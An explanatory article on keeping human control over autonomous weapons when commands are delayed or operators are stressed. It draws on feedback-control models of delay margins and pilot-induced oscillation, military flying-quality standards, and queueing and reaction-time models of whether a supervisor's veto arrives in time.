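# Human control of autonomous weapons under delay and combat stress

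## How a human decision reaches a weapon, and where it can fail

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines it in almost the same words. Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls this the standard view because the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many states and scholars share it. The definition is broad enough to include missiles that home on radar emissions, systems that intercept incoming missiles, and even landmines, so autonomous weapons in this sense have existed for decades.

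Most autonomous weapons work as part of a human-machine team, in which one or more people and machines share a task and have an agreed division of decisions. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives three main reasons why armed forces let the machine make some of those decisions: the radio link may fail or the enemy may jam it, the fight may move too fast for a person to steer the weapon, or there may be more machines than operators. Each of these might also prevent effective supervision. Jamming that blocks steering commands also blocks an order to stop, and a person who is too slow to aim at a hypersonic missile is probably too slow to check the machine's aim.

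People can lose control of a weapon they are officially supervising. Their orders may take effect too late, or stress, fatigue and damage may make the person or the machine less effective. Concern about late orders has reached public debate. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported on a hearing in Washington that September.

### The stages of an engagement

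In this example, one operator supervises an air-defence battery from a distant console, and the battery may fire only with the operator's approval. Its radar detects an aircraft, the operator approves an attack, and a missile flies toward the aircraft. The timings below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Stage | What happens | Seconds | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The radar finds the aircraft and software classifies it as hostile | 2 | Neither (information delay) |
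| Display | A symbol appears on the console | 1 | Neither (information delay) |
| Understanding | The operator notices the symbol and works out what it stands for | 8 | Reaction time |
| Decision | The operator approves the attack | 2 | Reaction time |
| Transmission | The order travels to the launcher | 1 | Actuation delay |
| Machine response | The launcher processes the order, turns and fires | 3 | Actuation delay |
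| Flight | The missile travels to the aircraft | 20 | Actuation delay |

Reaction time is the time a person takes to notice, understand and decide. Actuation delay is the time between the decision and its physical effect. In this example, the operator's reaction time is 10 seconds and the actuation delay is 24. Another 3 seconds pass before either begins, so the operator always sees a slightly old picture. The whole chain from first detection to impact takes 37 seconds, in which an airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers more than nine kilometres. The missile can follow the aircraft over that distance but cannot respond to a radio call, half a minute in, that shows the pilot is friendly.

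The two quantities need separate explanations because they have different remedies. Better training can help an operator make sense of the screen, which a faster radio link cannot do, but it will not speed up a slow launcher.

A remote operator depends completely on the display stage. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) points out that the operator has no sensory contact with the machine except through the interface. The operator therefore does not know about anything the interface leaves out. People gain or lose situation awareness through the interface, which means their ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next.

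The person's place in the chain also varies. Military writers often divide the chain into four steps (observe, orient, decide, act), and Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, note that a machine's autonomy can differ from step to step. The Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun, finds targets by itself with motion detectors but does not trigger itself. With many precision-guided munitions, a person picks the target, and the munition moves and triggers on its own. The chain also begins long before the radar contact. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that counts 24 stages from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself, with people making decisions at each stage. The table covers the seven stages where seconds matter.

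### The last point of recall

Every weapon has a last point of recall, after which no order can stop it. A mortar shell reaches that point when it is fired, as does a "fire and forget" missile, which homes on its target without further guidance from the launcher. Other weapons reach it later. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that loiters over an area before it strikes, left the operator in control until the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

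Even if a missile can be aborted late in its flight, the operator may be able to act only on events that happen early in it. Suppose the missile in the example accepts an abort command until 4 seconds before impact, in a 20-second flight. The command takes 1 second to arrive, so the operator must send it within 15 seconds of launch. If the operator again needs 10 seconds to notice, understand and decide, the warning must be on the screen within 5 seconds of launch. Detection and display take 3 seconds, so the event that prompts the warning must happen in the first 2 seconds of flight. The same subtraction gives the veto window, which is the time between the moment a person can know of an intended attack and the last moment at which anyone can stop it.

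If a drone can continue its attack without a radio signal, losing the signal makes the last point of recall come earlier, without anyone choosing it. According to Just Security, operators in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone strike on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could correct their course and detonate on impact even after they lost the signal.

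Some weapons are designed without a recall, so people can control them only before launch. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a guided torpedo. Few people would say that the torpedo makes a moral decision when it hits, because the crew made that decision when it left the ship. Their harder examples are a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound, and an uncrewed vessel with orders to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat. In both, people have settled less in advance and the machine has more to interpret. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this kind of control prior control and distinguish it from real-time control, which people exercise as the problem arises. Prior control gives people more time to think, but their information is older and less complete than it would be under real-time control. The researchers recommend combining the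 two by settling as much as possible beforehand and keeping the means to make last-minute changes.

A decision that was right when someone made it can fail because the information behind it is out of date by the time the weapon arrives. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. This raises the question of whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, even though no operator reacted slowly.

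### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The usual way to classify these weapons is by the human's place in the decision "loop." Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines three categories. With a human in the loop, the weapon delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires while an operator supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires without any human input, which is what most people mean by a fully autonomous weapon.

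In practice, when the operator does nothing, an in-the-loop weapon holds its fire while an on-the-loop weapon shoots, so the same delay produces opposite errors. With an in-the-loop weapon, a late approval means no shot, which may be a relief if the target was an airliner and a disaster if it was a missile on its way to the ship. With an on-the-loop weapon, a late veto means an unwanted shot. A fully autonomous weapon waits for no order after activation, so no order can arrive late, but it can act on an outdated judgment, as in the tank example. Switching a system from approval to veto changes which error a slow operator causes but does not make the operator any faster.

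Official American terms overlap with these but do not match them exactly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" with its operator-supervised ones, and "out of the loop" with full autonomy. But Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC) observed in 2013 that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers the supervised kind. Fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous, and so as "in the loop", although nobody can call them back. The label therefore means that a human starts the attack, whether or not anyone can stop it.

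The label can also change while the hardware stays the same. Anduril, an American arms company, marketed its Altius drone as a weapon with the operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call to attack or abort, which, as Just Security notes, puts the human in the loop. The people who field the drone chose this arrangement and could choose another. US rules don't block every such change, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the supposed US requirement for a human in the loop a myth. The Pentagon does require senior approval before anyone develops or fields most autonomous weapons. Its exemptions include supervised systems that select only materiel targets and defend bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", when a supervisor has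 the least time to object.

The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition gives no number of seconds, but it depends on timing, so a stop button that works only after the last point of recall would not meet it. Human Rights Watch similarly counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person is on the loop but the supervision is so limited that it makes no difference.

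A timely approval doesn't guarantee human control either, because an operator can approve within a second by agreeing with whatever the machine proposes. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The US delegation to the UN talks on these weapons, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, made the related point that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgment.

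### Two kinds of lost efficiency

An order can lose force as well as arrive late. "Lost efficiency" has two meanings in this field, and writers who confuse them make unclear claims about both.

Loss of effectiveness is a reduction in the machine's response to a given command. Effectiveness is measured from 0, meaning no response, to 1, meaning full response. A drone with a damaged control surface that turns 6 degrees when the operator commands 10 has an effectiveness of 0.6. The operator can compensate for a moderate loss by commanding a larger turn, if they notice the shortfall in time. With a long delay, the operator may correct the same error twice and swing the drone too far the other way, then too far back. In feedback theory, the longest delay a feedback loop can have before it becomes unstable is called the delay margin.

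Loss of operator efficiency is a fall in the speed or accuracy of a person's work under stress, fatigue or overload. Slower reactions lengthen the timeline. If exhaustion doubles the operator's reaction time in the missile example from 10 seconds to 20, the operator cannot stop the missile in response to any warning that appears after launch. A tired operator may also decide as fast as ever but mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one, an error that measuring reaction time would not reveal.

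The Pentagon's definition of "failure" groups human error and faulty human-machine interaction with malfunctions, degraded communications, jamming and enemy decoys. This broad definition suits a directive that aims to prevent unintended attacks from any cause. Anyone investigating why a particular weapon hit the wrong target, however, has to separate human from technical causes because they need different remedies. Resting the crew will not repair a rudder. Human and technical problems can also make each other worse, since a sluggish machine needs more corrections, which add work for an operator who may already have too much.

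### Meaningful human control

Much of the debate about how much control is enough is about "meaningful human control", the disputed standard that people must have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. Richard Moyes, head of the British campaign group Article 36, coined the phrase in 2013. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the group asked that operators and planners have adequate information about each attack, that a person start it by a positive action, and that those responsible answer for the outcome. Heather Roff, who later developed the idea with Moyes, insists in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that it means processes and rules rather than physical control, whereas van Diggelen and colleagues say it requires sufficient time and situation awareness.

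### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about these failures comes from mathematical models, experiments, accident investigations, battlefield reports and legal texts, few of which were produced to study autonomous weapons. Puscas notes that the vast majority of the available research concerns automation, meaning systems that behave predictably, and she draws several of her own examples from the vehicle industry. She argues that the lessons also apply to autonomous systems, because operators often cannot tell the difference and may face very similar problems. This is plausible when an operator must suddenly take back control of a drone, as a driver might of a car, but less certain when an enemy is jamming the link and sending decoys.

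The other sources also have gaps. Models give exact results, but only for simplified operators and machines. Accident investigations reconstruct decisions made in real danger, but only in cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often supervision works. Battlefield reports are mostly about drones that a person steers throughout, and the armies and manufacturers who supply the details have reasons to present them favourably. Legal texts set out what a person must be able to do, but seldom whether anyone can do it in the time available. Some of the most relevant rules are secret. Firlej and Taeihagh used only public documents and warn that classified rules of engagement may contain more detail on what operators have to do.

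## What feedback theory says about delay and lost effectiveness

An operator steering a drone toward a moving truck watches the gap between the two on a screen, moves the stick to close it, and watches again. Engineers call this a feedback loop, because the result of each action guides the next. Feedback lets the operator steer without knowing the wind speed or the drone's exact weight, because they can see any resulting error on the screen and correct it. Delay makes these corrections less effective. With a delay of half a second, the operator responds to the gap as it was half a second ago, and may still be steering left after the drone has crossed the truck's path. People make the same mistake with an unfamiliar shower when they keep turning the tap because the water is still cold, and it then gets too hot.

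The mathematical study of people in such loops began with weapons. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) credits the first measurements to Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in England who studied how gunners steered a power-driven gun during the Second World War. Tustin hoped that a gunner's movements would be roughly proportional to the aiming error, so that engineers could apply the theory they already used for automatic machinery. Two American groups studied gun aiming at about the same time, and after the war the US Navy and Air Force paid for similar research on pilots.

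### The crossover model

McRuer and Krendel introduce their model with recordings of a professional instructor pilot. The pilot pressed a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger to control a machine simulated by an analogue computer. The screen showed only the error, which was the difference between where the machine was and where it should have been, and the pilot tried to keep it at zero. The target's movement looked random, so the pilot could not learn its path. The experimenters also changed how the machine responded.

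When the stick set the machine's speed, the pilot's hand movements nearly copied the error, scaled and 0.14 seconds late. When the stick set acceleration, as in a spacecraft with its damping switched off, the pilot had to respond to how fast the error was changing, and the delay rose to 0.43 seconds. With an unstable machine, which ran away unless someone held it in place, the delay fell to 0.07 seconds. These figures are rough because they come from one person and the researchers found them by sliding one trace over another until they matched.

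The pilot behaved differently with each machine, but the pilot and machine together behaved in nearly the same way every time. The crossover model is a formula for this combined behaviour:

rate of correction now = ω_c × (error τ seconds ago)

The crossover frequency, ω_c, measures how quickly the operator corrects errors. At ω_c = 4 radians per second, the operator corrects a one-metre error at an initial rate of four metres per second. The delay, τ, covers the whole control loop, and Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, include both the system's delays and the pilot's own lags in it. For a remotely steered weapon, τ therefore includes the operator's reaction time, the actuation delay and the age of the picture on the screen. The reaction time here is a fraction of a second, because the operator has already decided what to follow.

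Control engineers usually write the model as a response to errors that swing back and forth at a frequency ω:

ω_c·e^(−jωτ)/(jω)

Here j is the square root of −1, used to keep track of lag. The formula gives the size and lateness of the correction. The correction is ω_c/ω times the size of the error, so it is strong for slow errors and weak for fast ones. The two are equal in size at ω = ω_c, the crossing point that gives the model its name. Engineers measure lateness as an angle, with 360° for a full swing. The j in the denominator adds 90°, because a correction in speed takes time to build up into a change of position. The delay adds a further ωτ.

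### How much delay a loop can bear

If the correction lags by 180°, or half a swing, it arrives when the error has changed sign and makes the error larger. If it is also as large as the error, the swings never die out. Engineers therefore take the lag at the crossover frequency and see how far it falls short of 180°. They call the difference the phase margin:

phase margin = 180° − 90° − ω_cτ = 90° − ω_cτ, with ω_cτ converted to degrees

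The margin vanishes when ω_cτ reaches 90°, which is π/2 radians. The delay margin, the longest delay the loop can bear, is therefore:

τ_max = π/(2ω_c)

At this limit the delay lasts exactly a quarter of a swing. The operator's strongest correction, meant for the error at its largest, takes effect just as the error reaches zero and pushes the machine off target in the opposite direction.

Suppose a pilot steers with ω_c = 4 radians per second and a total delay of 0.2 seconds. Then ω_cτ is 0.8 radians, or about 46°, which leaves a phase margin of about 44°. The delay margin is 0.39 seconds. If the pilot moves to a remote console and the radio link adds 0.25 seconds, the total delay of 0.45 seconds exceeds that limit, and each swing is larger than the last.

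The operator can recover by steering more gently. Any ω_c below 3.5 would stop the swings from growing, although just below that value they would fade slowly. To restore the 44° margin, the operator would have to reduce ω_c to about 1.8, less than half its original value.

Gentler steering is less accurate. For targets that move slowly compared with the loop, McRuer and Krendel calculate that the mean squared error is one third of (ω_i/ω_c)² times the target's mean squared motion, where ω_i is the highest frequency in that motion. If ω_i is 1 radian per second, the typical error is about 14 percent of the target's typical motion at ω_c = 4 and about 32 percent at ω_c = 1.8. The link delay therefore more than doubles the error, even though the operator has made the loop stable again by steering more gently.

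According to the US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a pilot in a demanding tracking task typically has a gain margin of about 1.5, so the loop would reach the edge of instability if either the pilot or the aircraft responded 50 percent more strongly. In the crossover model, stability depends only on the product ω_cτ, so a loop that can tolerate 50 percent more gain can also tolerate 50 percent more delay. With the same gain margin and a total delay of 0.3 seconds, an operator could tolerate only 0.15 seconds more.

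### When commands lose force

Delay is only one of the two faults. The other is loss of effectiveness, for which Eraslan and colleagues give damaged control surfaces and an engine that has struck birds as possible causes. With λ for the effectiveness, from 0 to 1, the machine corrects at λω_c times the old error, and λω_c replaces ω_c throughout the model:

phase margin = 90° − λω_cτ

τ_max = π/(2λω_c)

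If effectiveness halves, the delay margin in the example doubles from 0.39 to 0.79 seconds. The remote operator, whose 0.45-second delay made the healthy machine unstable, could steer the damaged one with a phase margin of about 38°. The effects of the two faults therefore do not simply add. Damage makes the machine respond more slowly, so it tolerates late corrections better but follows its target less closely. By the rule above, halving the crossover frequency doubles the error.

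This result assumes that the operator keeps moving the stick as before, but a skilled operator probably would not. An operator who notices the weak response can push twice as hard, which restores both the original accuracy and the original delay margin. But this becomes dangerous if the machine recovers, for example because a backup hydraulic system takes over. Until the operator notices and eases off, the effective ω_c is 8 and the delay margin is just under 0.2 seconds. Even with no radio link, the original pilot's delay would slightly exceed that margin.

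The same formulas can describe some losses of operator efficiency. McRuer and Krendel argue that changes in a pilot's condition or surroundings should appear as changes in ω_c or τ. They give the example of training, where ω_c rises with practice and then levels off. A tired operator who reacts more slowly has a larger τ, while one who responds more weakly has a smaller ω_c, which has the same effect on the loop as damage to the machine.

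### A machine that drifts away by itself

The crossover model can make lost effectiveness look almost harmless, because a neglected machine in the earlier examples merely stays where it is or keeps moving as it was. Some machines get worse when left alone. A modern fighter such as the Swedish JAS 39 Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, as Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen (1997), in *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen*, note. Without constant correction, a small deviation grows into a large one. The simplest equation for such a machine is:

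x′(t) = a·x(t) − λK·x(t−τ)

Here x is the deviation from the intended position and x′ is its rate of change. The constant a sets how fast the deviation grows without correction, K is how strongly the operator corrects it, λ is the effectiveness, and τ is the delay. With a = 1 per second, an uncorrected deviation doubles about every 0.7 seconds.

Without delay, the equation reduces to x′ = (a − λK)·x, and the deviation shrinks only if λK is greater than a. To find the longest tolerable delay, take the borderline case in which the machine swings at a frequency ω and the swings neither grow nor fade. Substituting x = e^(jωt) gives:

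jω = a − λK·e^(−jωτ)

The real and imaginary parts must balance separately, so λK·cos(ωτ) = a and λK·sin(ωτ) = ω. Squaring and adding these gives ω = √((λK)² − a²), and the cosine equation gives ωτ = arccos(a/λK). Dividing one by the other gives the limit:

τ_max = arccos(a/λK)/√((λK)² − a²)

If a is zero, this becomes π/(2λK), the same limit as in the crossover model. The table gives the longest tolerable delay for a = 1 per second.

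| Strength of correction, K | At full effectiveness | At half effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 s | Control fails |
| 2.5 | 0.51 s | 0.86 s |
| 4 | 0.34 s | 0.60 s |

An operator who corrects with K = 2 can tolerate a delay of 0.60 seconds, but if damage halves effectiveness, the correction only equals the drift and the machine never returns to its course. With K = 4 the operator keeps control after the halving, but can tolerate only 0.34 seconds of delay before the damage. A higher K therefore protects against damage but reduces the delay the operator can tolerate. Above 0.60 seconds, no fixed K works both before and after the halving, because the damage requires a K above 2 and the delay requires a K below 2.

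The drift also limits how much delay is tolerable. As λK falls toward a, the longest tolerable delay rises toward 1/a (one second here) without reaching it. Doubling the rate of divergence halves this limit. The equation assumes a correction proportional to the deviation, so an operator who anticipates the motion can tolerate somewhat more delay. But Stein (2003) observes in the lecture *Respect the Unstable* that some machines diverge too fast for any manual control, and that mistakes in the automatic controls that replace it can kill people.

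Many drones have an onboard computer that keeps them level, so the remote operator steers a machine that is already stable. A slow radio link doesn't delay the computer's corrections, but a broken propeller or damaged control surface reduces the effect of both the computer's commands and the operator's.

### Running out of control range

All of these formulas assume that a larger command always produces a larger effect. Real actuators, the motors and hydraulic cylinders that move a machine's controls, have limits. A rudder that can turn only 20 degrees will stay at 20 however far the pilot pushes, which engineers call saturation.

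Capacity for maneuver is the control range left before saturation. For a single actuator, Eraslan and colleagues calculate it as 1 − |u|/u_max, where u is the current deflection and u_max the maximum. If a turn needs 12 degrees of rudder and the limit is 20, 40 percent of the range remains. If the rudder then loses half its effectiveness, the same turn would need 24 degrees, which is beyond the limit. At full deflection, the rudder would supply 83 percent of what the turn needs and have nothing left to counter a gust. To score a whole flight, the researchers take the smallest reserve among the actuators at each moment after the damage, average it over time, and compare the result with the reserve they wanted.

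Moorhouse and Woodcock (1982), in *Background Information and User Guide for MIL-F-8785C*, a guide to the US military's flying-quality specification, report that in 1919 the British traced several losses of unstable aeroplanes to a lack of control range, which left pilots unable to complete a loop that had flattened at the top. They advise designers to allow for "the stress of combat" and for differences in skill among service pilots when deciding how much control range an aircraft needs.

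Saturation also changes how the two faults combine. In the drifting machine, the strongest possible correction is λ·u_max, so nobody can recover a deviation that has grown beyond λ·u_max/a. During the delay the deviation grows by a factor of e^(aτ) before any correction takes effect. The largest disturbance from which the machine can recover is therefore:

x_max = (λ·u_max/a)·e^(−aτ)

With a = 1 per second, halving the effectiveness halves this limit, and a delay of half a second cuts the remainder by 39 percent, leaving about 30 percent of the original. A damaged machine is therefore no more tolerant of delay than an undamaged one when it is near the limits of its controls.

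One remedy is for the pilot to let the autopilot follow a less demanding course after damage, so that some control range remains for the next disturbance. Eraslan and colleagues call this graceful command degradation. They also propose that pilots watch the remaining range to judge when to take over from a failing autopilot, an idea they tested in a simulator.

### Oscillations that the pilot sustains

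In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's own late corrections keep the aircraft swinging back and forth. According to the National Research Council, when the pilot is trying to reduce an error, the frequency is typically 2 to 5 radians per second, or one full swing every one to three seconds. Many of these oscillations are mild and disappear as the pilot gets used to the aircraft. If there is room, the pilot can often end one by letting go of the stick.

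The Council divides the serious cases into three categories. In Category I, the aircraft responds in proportion to the pilot's commands, as in the crossover model, and the usual causes are too much lag or an aircraft that is too sensitive or too sluggish. In Category II, the actuators reach their position or speed limits. Category III covers more complicated changes, such as a flight computer that switches modes during an oscillation.

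The speed limits in Category II are especially relevant to delay. An actuator follows small commands almost at once. When a command swings too widely for the actuator to keep up, the control surface is still moving one way after the pilot has reversed the stick. The Council compares the effect to a sudden increase in the loop's time delay. A slight increase in the pilot's movements can set it off, and in aircraft with electronic controls the pilot may not feel it in the stick.

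A Gripen crashed in this way at a public display in Stockholm in 1993. The pilot rolled the aircraft level so sharply that its control surfaces reached their position limits and then their speed limits. When the aircraft rolled further than expected, the pilot reversed the stick, which demanded even more of the actuators. Analysts later found that the effective delay between a pitch command and the aircraft's response had risen from less than 0.1 seconds to about 0.8. The pilot ejected 5.9 seconds into the sequence, and nobody was hurt. Rundqwist and colleagues, engineers at the manufacturer Saab, write that the Gripen's control system typically gives a phase margin of 45° and that a saturated speed limiter drastically reduces it. In the crossover model, with ω_c = 4, a 45° margin allows for only about 0.2 seconds of added delay.

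The Space Shuttle had a similar problem near touchdown on the last free flight of its landing tests. *Analysis of a longitudinal pilot-induced oscillation* reports that the pilot's inputs had a frequency of 3 to 3.5 radians per second and were large enough to exceed a speed limit in the pitch controls. In the crossover model, a steady oscillation at that frequency implies a total delay of about half a second. The shuttle was more complicated than the model, so the comparison is rough.

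Easing off is harder when the task demands precision. US test pilots flew an F-14 fighter on a backup control system that cut the top speed of its tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. As they approached a tanker aircraft, they found the F-14 easy to handle until it was about five feet from the refuelling basket. On contact it began to oscillate, and before it came free it was above the tanker's tail and banked at 90 degrees. Instruments on a later flight, which ended in a similar way, showed that the pilot's inputs had tripled in the last seconds. The pilot had switched from flying in formation with the tanker, which required accuracy in feet, to aiming at the basket, which required accuracy in inches. An operator guiding a drone into a vehicle may make the same switch just before impact, so a control loop that was stable during the approach could become unstable.

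The pilot can easily be blamed for such events. The National Research Council committee believed that in most severe cases attributed to pilot error, the aircraft's behaviour had misled the pilot into making things worse. An analyst can often work out afterwards what the pilot should have done, but the pilot could seldom have worked it out in the time available.

### How much delay military standards allow

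MIL-F-8785C, the US military's specification for piloted aeroplanes, sets numerical limits on acceptable delay and grades flying qualities at three levels. Moorhouse and Woodcock reprint its text.

| Level | What it means for the pilot | Longest allowable delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aircraft is clearly adequate for the task | 0.10 s |
| 2 | The pilot can do the task, with more work or poorer results | 0.20 s |
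| 3 | The pilot can fly safely, but the work is excessive or the results inadequate | 0.25 s |

The delay runs from when the pilot suddenly applies force to the control until the aircraft begins to respond. The limits therefore cover actuation delay but not the pilot's reaction time. They apply to control inputs of every size, which is meant to identify aircraft that respond well to small stick movements but badly to large ones.

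The limits rest largely on pilots' opinions. In one set of flights with an otherwise good aircraft, each extra tenth of a second of delay worsened pilots' ratings by about three and a half points on a ten-point scale. Most of the data came from fighters. Moorhouse and Woodcock thought that large aircraft might tolerate longer delays but found too little evidence to set separate limits for them.

In the earlier example, the radio link's 0.25-second delay uses up the whole Level 3 allowance by itself, leaving none for the drone's flight computer and actuators. The comparison with piloted aircraft is imperfect because a pilot on board, unlike a remote operator, can feel the aircraft move and react before the instruments show it. On the other hand, an operator who only tells a drone where to go, and leaves the flying to its autopilot, can tolerate a much longer delay.

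The numbers are also old, and their legal force has changed. The Department of Defense (1997) cancelled a later flying-qualities standard, MIL-STD-1797A, and kept its technical content in a handbook "for guidance only". A new version was being prepared by 2020, when *NASA's Flying Qualities Research Contributions to MIL-STD-1797C* (Mitchell, Klyde and colleagues, 2020) recommended changes to it.

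### Steering is different from deciding to fire

These models work best for a trained person who gives full attention to one steering task under steady conditions. Even then, some of the person's behaviour is irregular. McRuer and Krendel call this part the remnant and treat it as noise. Eraslan and colleagues warn that models of this kind may fail when something goes badly wrong with the aircraft, which is when investigators would most like to rely on them. Later researchers have tried to model pilots who adjust as conditions change. In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020), the simulated pilot adapts toward the behaviour described by the crossover model. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) covers a pilot whose aircraft has a controller that also adapts, so the pilot has to predict a machine whose behaviour keeps changing.

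Even a better pilot model would describe only steering. It applies to an operator who flies a drone into a target, aims a gun by hand or guides a missile from a screen, because each of them makes many small corrections and sees the result of every one. The operator of the air-defence battery described earlier makes one decision, whether to approve the attack. Putting that operator's reaction time of 10 seconds into the delay formula would give a maximum crossover frequency of 0.16 radians per second, but that number would be meaningless because the operator never steers the missile. A late veto has no effect, rather than causing oscillation, and the operator gets no second attempt. Whether a veto comes in time depends on the length of the veto window and on how many other decisions are waiting for the same person, so predicting this requires models of timing and queues.

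## Models of overloaded supervisors and of combat

A supervisor who approves or vetoes attacks may face several alerts at once. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, treats the supervisor as a server, like a clerk at a counter, and the alerts as customers. In *Modeling Supervisory Control in the Air Defense Warfare Domain with Queueing Theory*, DiVita, Morris and Osga, researchers at a US Navy laboratory, applied the theory to air defence. A simple version can show how fatigue delays an operator's decisions.

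### A supervisor with a queue

In this illustrative example, alerts arrive at random, on average once a minute, and one operator needs an average of 40 seconds for each. The operator takes them in order and drops none. The standard model also assumes that handling times vary randomly, with many short ones and a few long ones. If λ is the number of alerts that arrive per minute and μ is the number the operator can handle per minute, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its handling is:

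mean wait plus handling = 1/(μ − λ)

An operator who takes 40 seconds per alert can handle 1.5 alerts a minute, so the average time is 1/(1.5 − 1), or 2 minutes. The table shows what happens if stress slows the operator down.

| Working speed | Handling time | Share of time busy | Mean wait plus handling | Alerts finished within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40 s | 67% | 2 min | 39% |
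| Cut by a quarter | 53 s | 89% | 8 min | 12% |
| Cut by a third | 60 s | 100% | Grows without limit | Falls toward zero |

When a supervisor's speed falls by a quarter, each alert takes only 13 seconds longer to handle, but the average alert takes six minutes longer to clear because it spends nearly all of that extra time waiting. Someone who saw only the late orders might blame the radio link rather than the supervisor's slower work.

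Alerts wait because their arrivals and handling times are irregular. If alerts arrived exactly once a minute and each took exactly 53 seconds to handle, none would wait. If they arrived at random but all took equally long to handle, the average wait before handling would be half as long as in the model. The 8-minute figure is a long-run average, which would take hours to reach from an empty queue.

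In a short attack, the size of the surge matters more. If ten alerts arrive together, the operator spends six minutes on the first nine before reaching the last. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output, gives a general rule for surges. If the load over any stretch of time never exceeds capacity by more than a fixed number of items, the backlog can never grow by more than that number. If the average load stays above capacity, the backlog grows without limit.

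Random arrival is a doubtful assumption in war, because an enemy can send decoys when the operator is busiest. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article in an Australian Army journal, uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for mistaking other people's deliberate actions for the randomness of nature. The queue model commits this fallacy, so it probably understates the delay a capable enemy could cause.

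A second operator would cut the average from 8 minutes to about 66 seconds if both work at the reduced speed and share one queue. But this assumes that the second operator's performance stays no worse than the first's. Shmerko, Yanushkevich and colleagues (2022), in *Stress Propagation in Human-Robot Teams Based on Computational Logic Model*, treat stress as an infection that passes between human teammates, while robots can detect it but not catch it. They write that their model needs no additional data for calibration, so it describes how stress might spread through a crew but doesn't measure how fast.

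Sending the operator fewer alerts also shortens the queue. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes software that refers uncertain cases to human experts. When the experts reach capacity, the software accepts a higher error rate and refers fewer cases. In a weapon, the same design would leave more decisions to the machine during the heaviest attacks.

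The operator can also examine alerts less carefully or skip them, which with an on-the-loop weapon means that nobody checks the attack. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) models a computer that recommends how closely the operator should look at each task and allows skipping to keep the queue stable. Operators may also skip alerts unintentionally. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016) describes a person managing several drones who becomes more likely to ignore a request as recent requests accumulate.

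### The chance that a veto arrives in time

Averages say little about a single veto, which either arrives in time or does not. Suppose an on-the-loop weapon gives its operator a veto window of 10 seconds, and the order to stop needs 2 seconds to take effect. The operator then has 8 seconds to react. Reaction times have a long tail of slow responses, so a common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the reaction time follows a bell curve. With a median of 4 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, about two thirds of reactions take between 2.4 and 6.6 seconds. The chance of a timely veto is:

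P = Φ[ln((W − d)/m)/s]

W is the veto window, d the actuation delay, m the median reaction time and s the log standard deviation. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. In the example, ln(8/4)/0.5 is 1.39, and Φ(1.39) is about 92 percent. The figures in the table are illustrative and describe no real weapon. The last column repeats the calculation for a 6-second window.

| Case | 10-second window | 6-second window |
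|---|---|---|
| Median reaction 4 s, delay 2 s | 92% | 50% |
| Delay doubled to 4 s | 79% | 8% |
| Median reaction slowed to 6 s | 72% | 21% |
| Both | 50% | 1% |

With the 10-second window, the longer delay lowers the share of vetoes that arrive in time by 13 percentage points, and the slower reaction lowers it by 20. Together they lower it by 42 points, more than the sum of 33. Without either problem, the operator has time to spare, so most vetoes still arrive in time when only one is present. When both are present, each uses up spare time that would have absorbed the other.

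The two problems compound in this way only when the time window has some slack. With the 6-second window, half of all vetoes are late even without either problem, and either one alone removes most of the rest. Together they remove fewer vetoes than the sum of their separate losses, because either one leaves few on-time vetoes for the other to remove.

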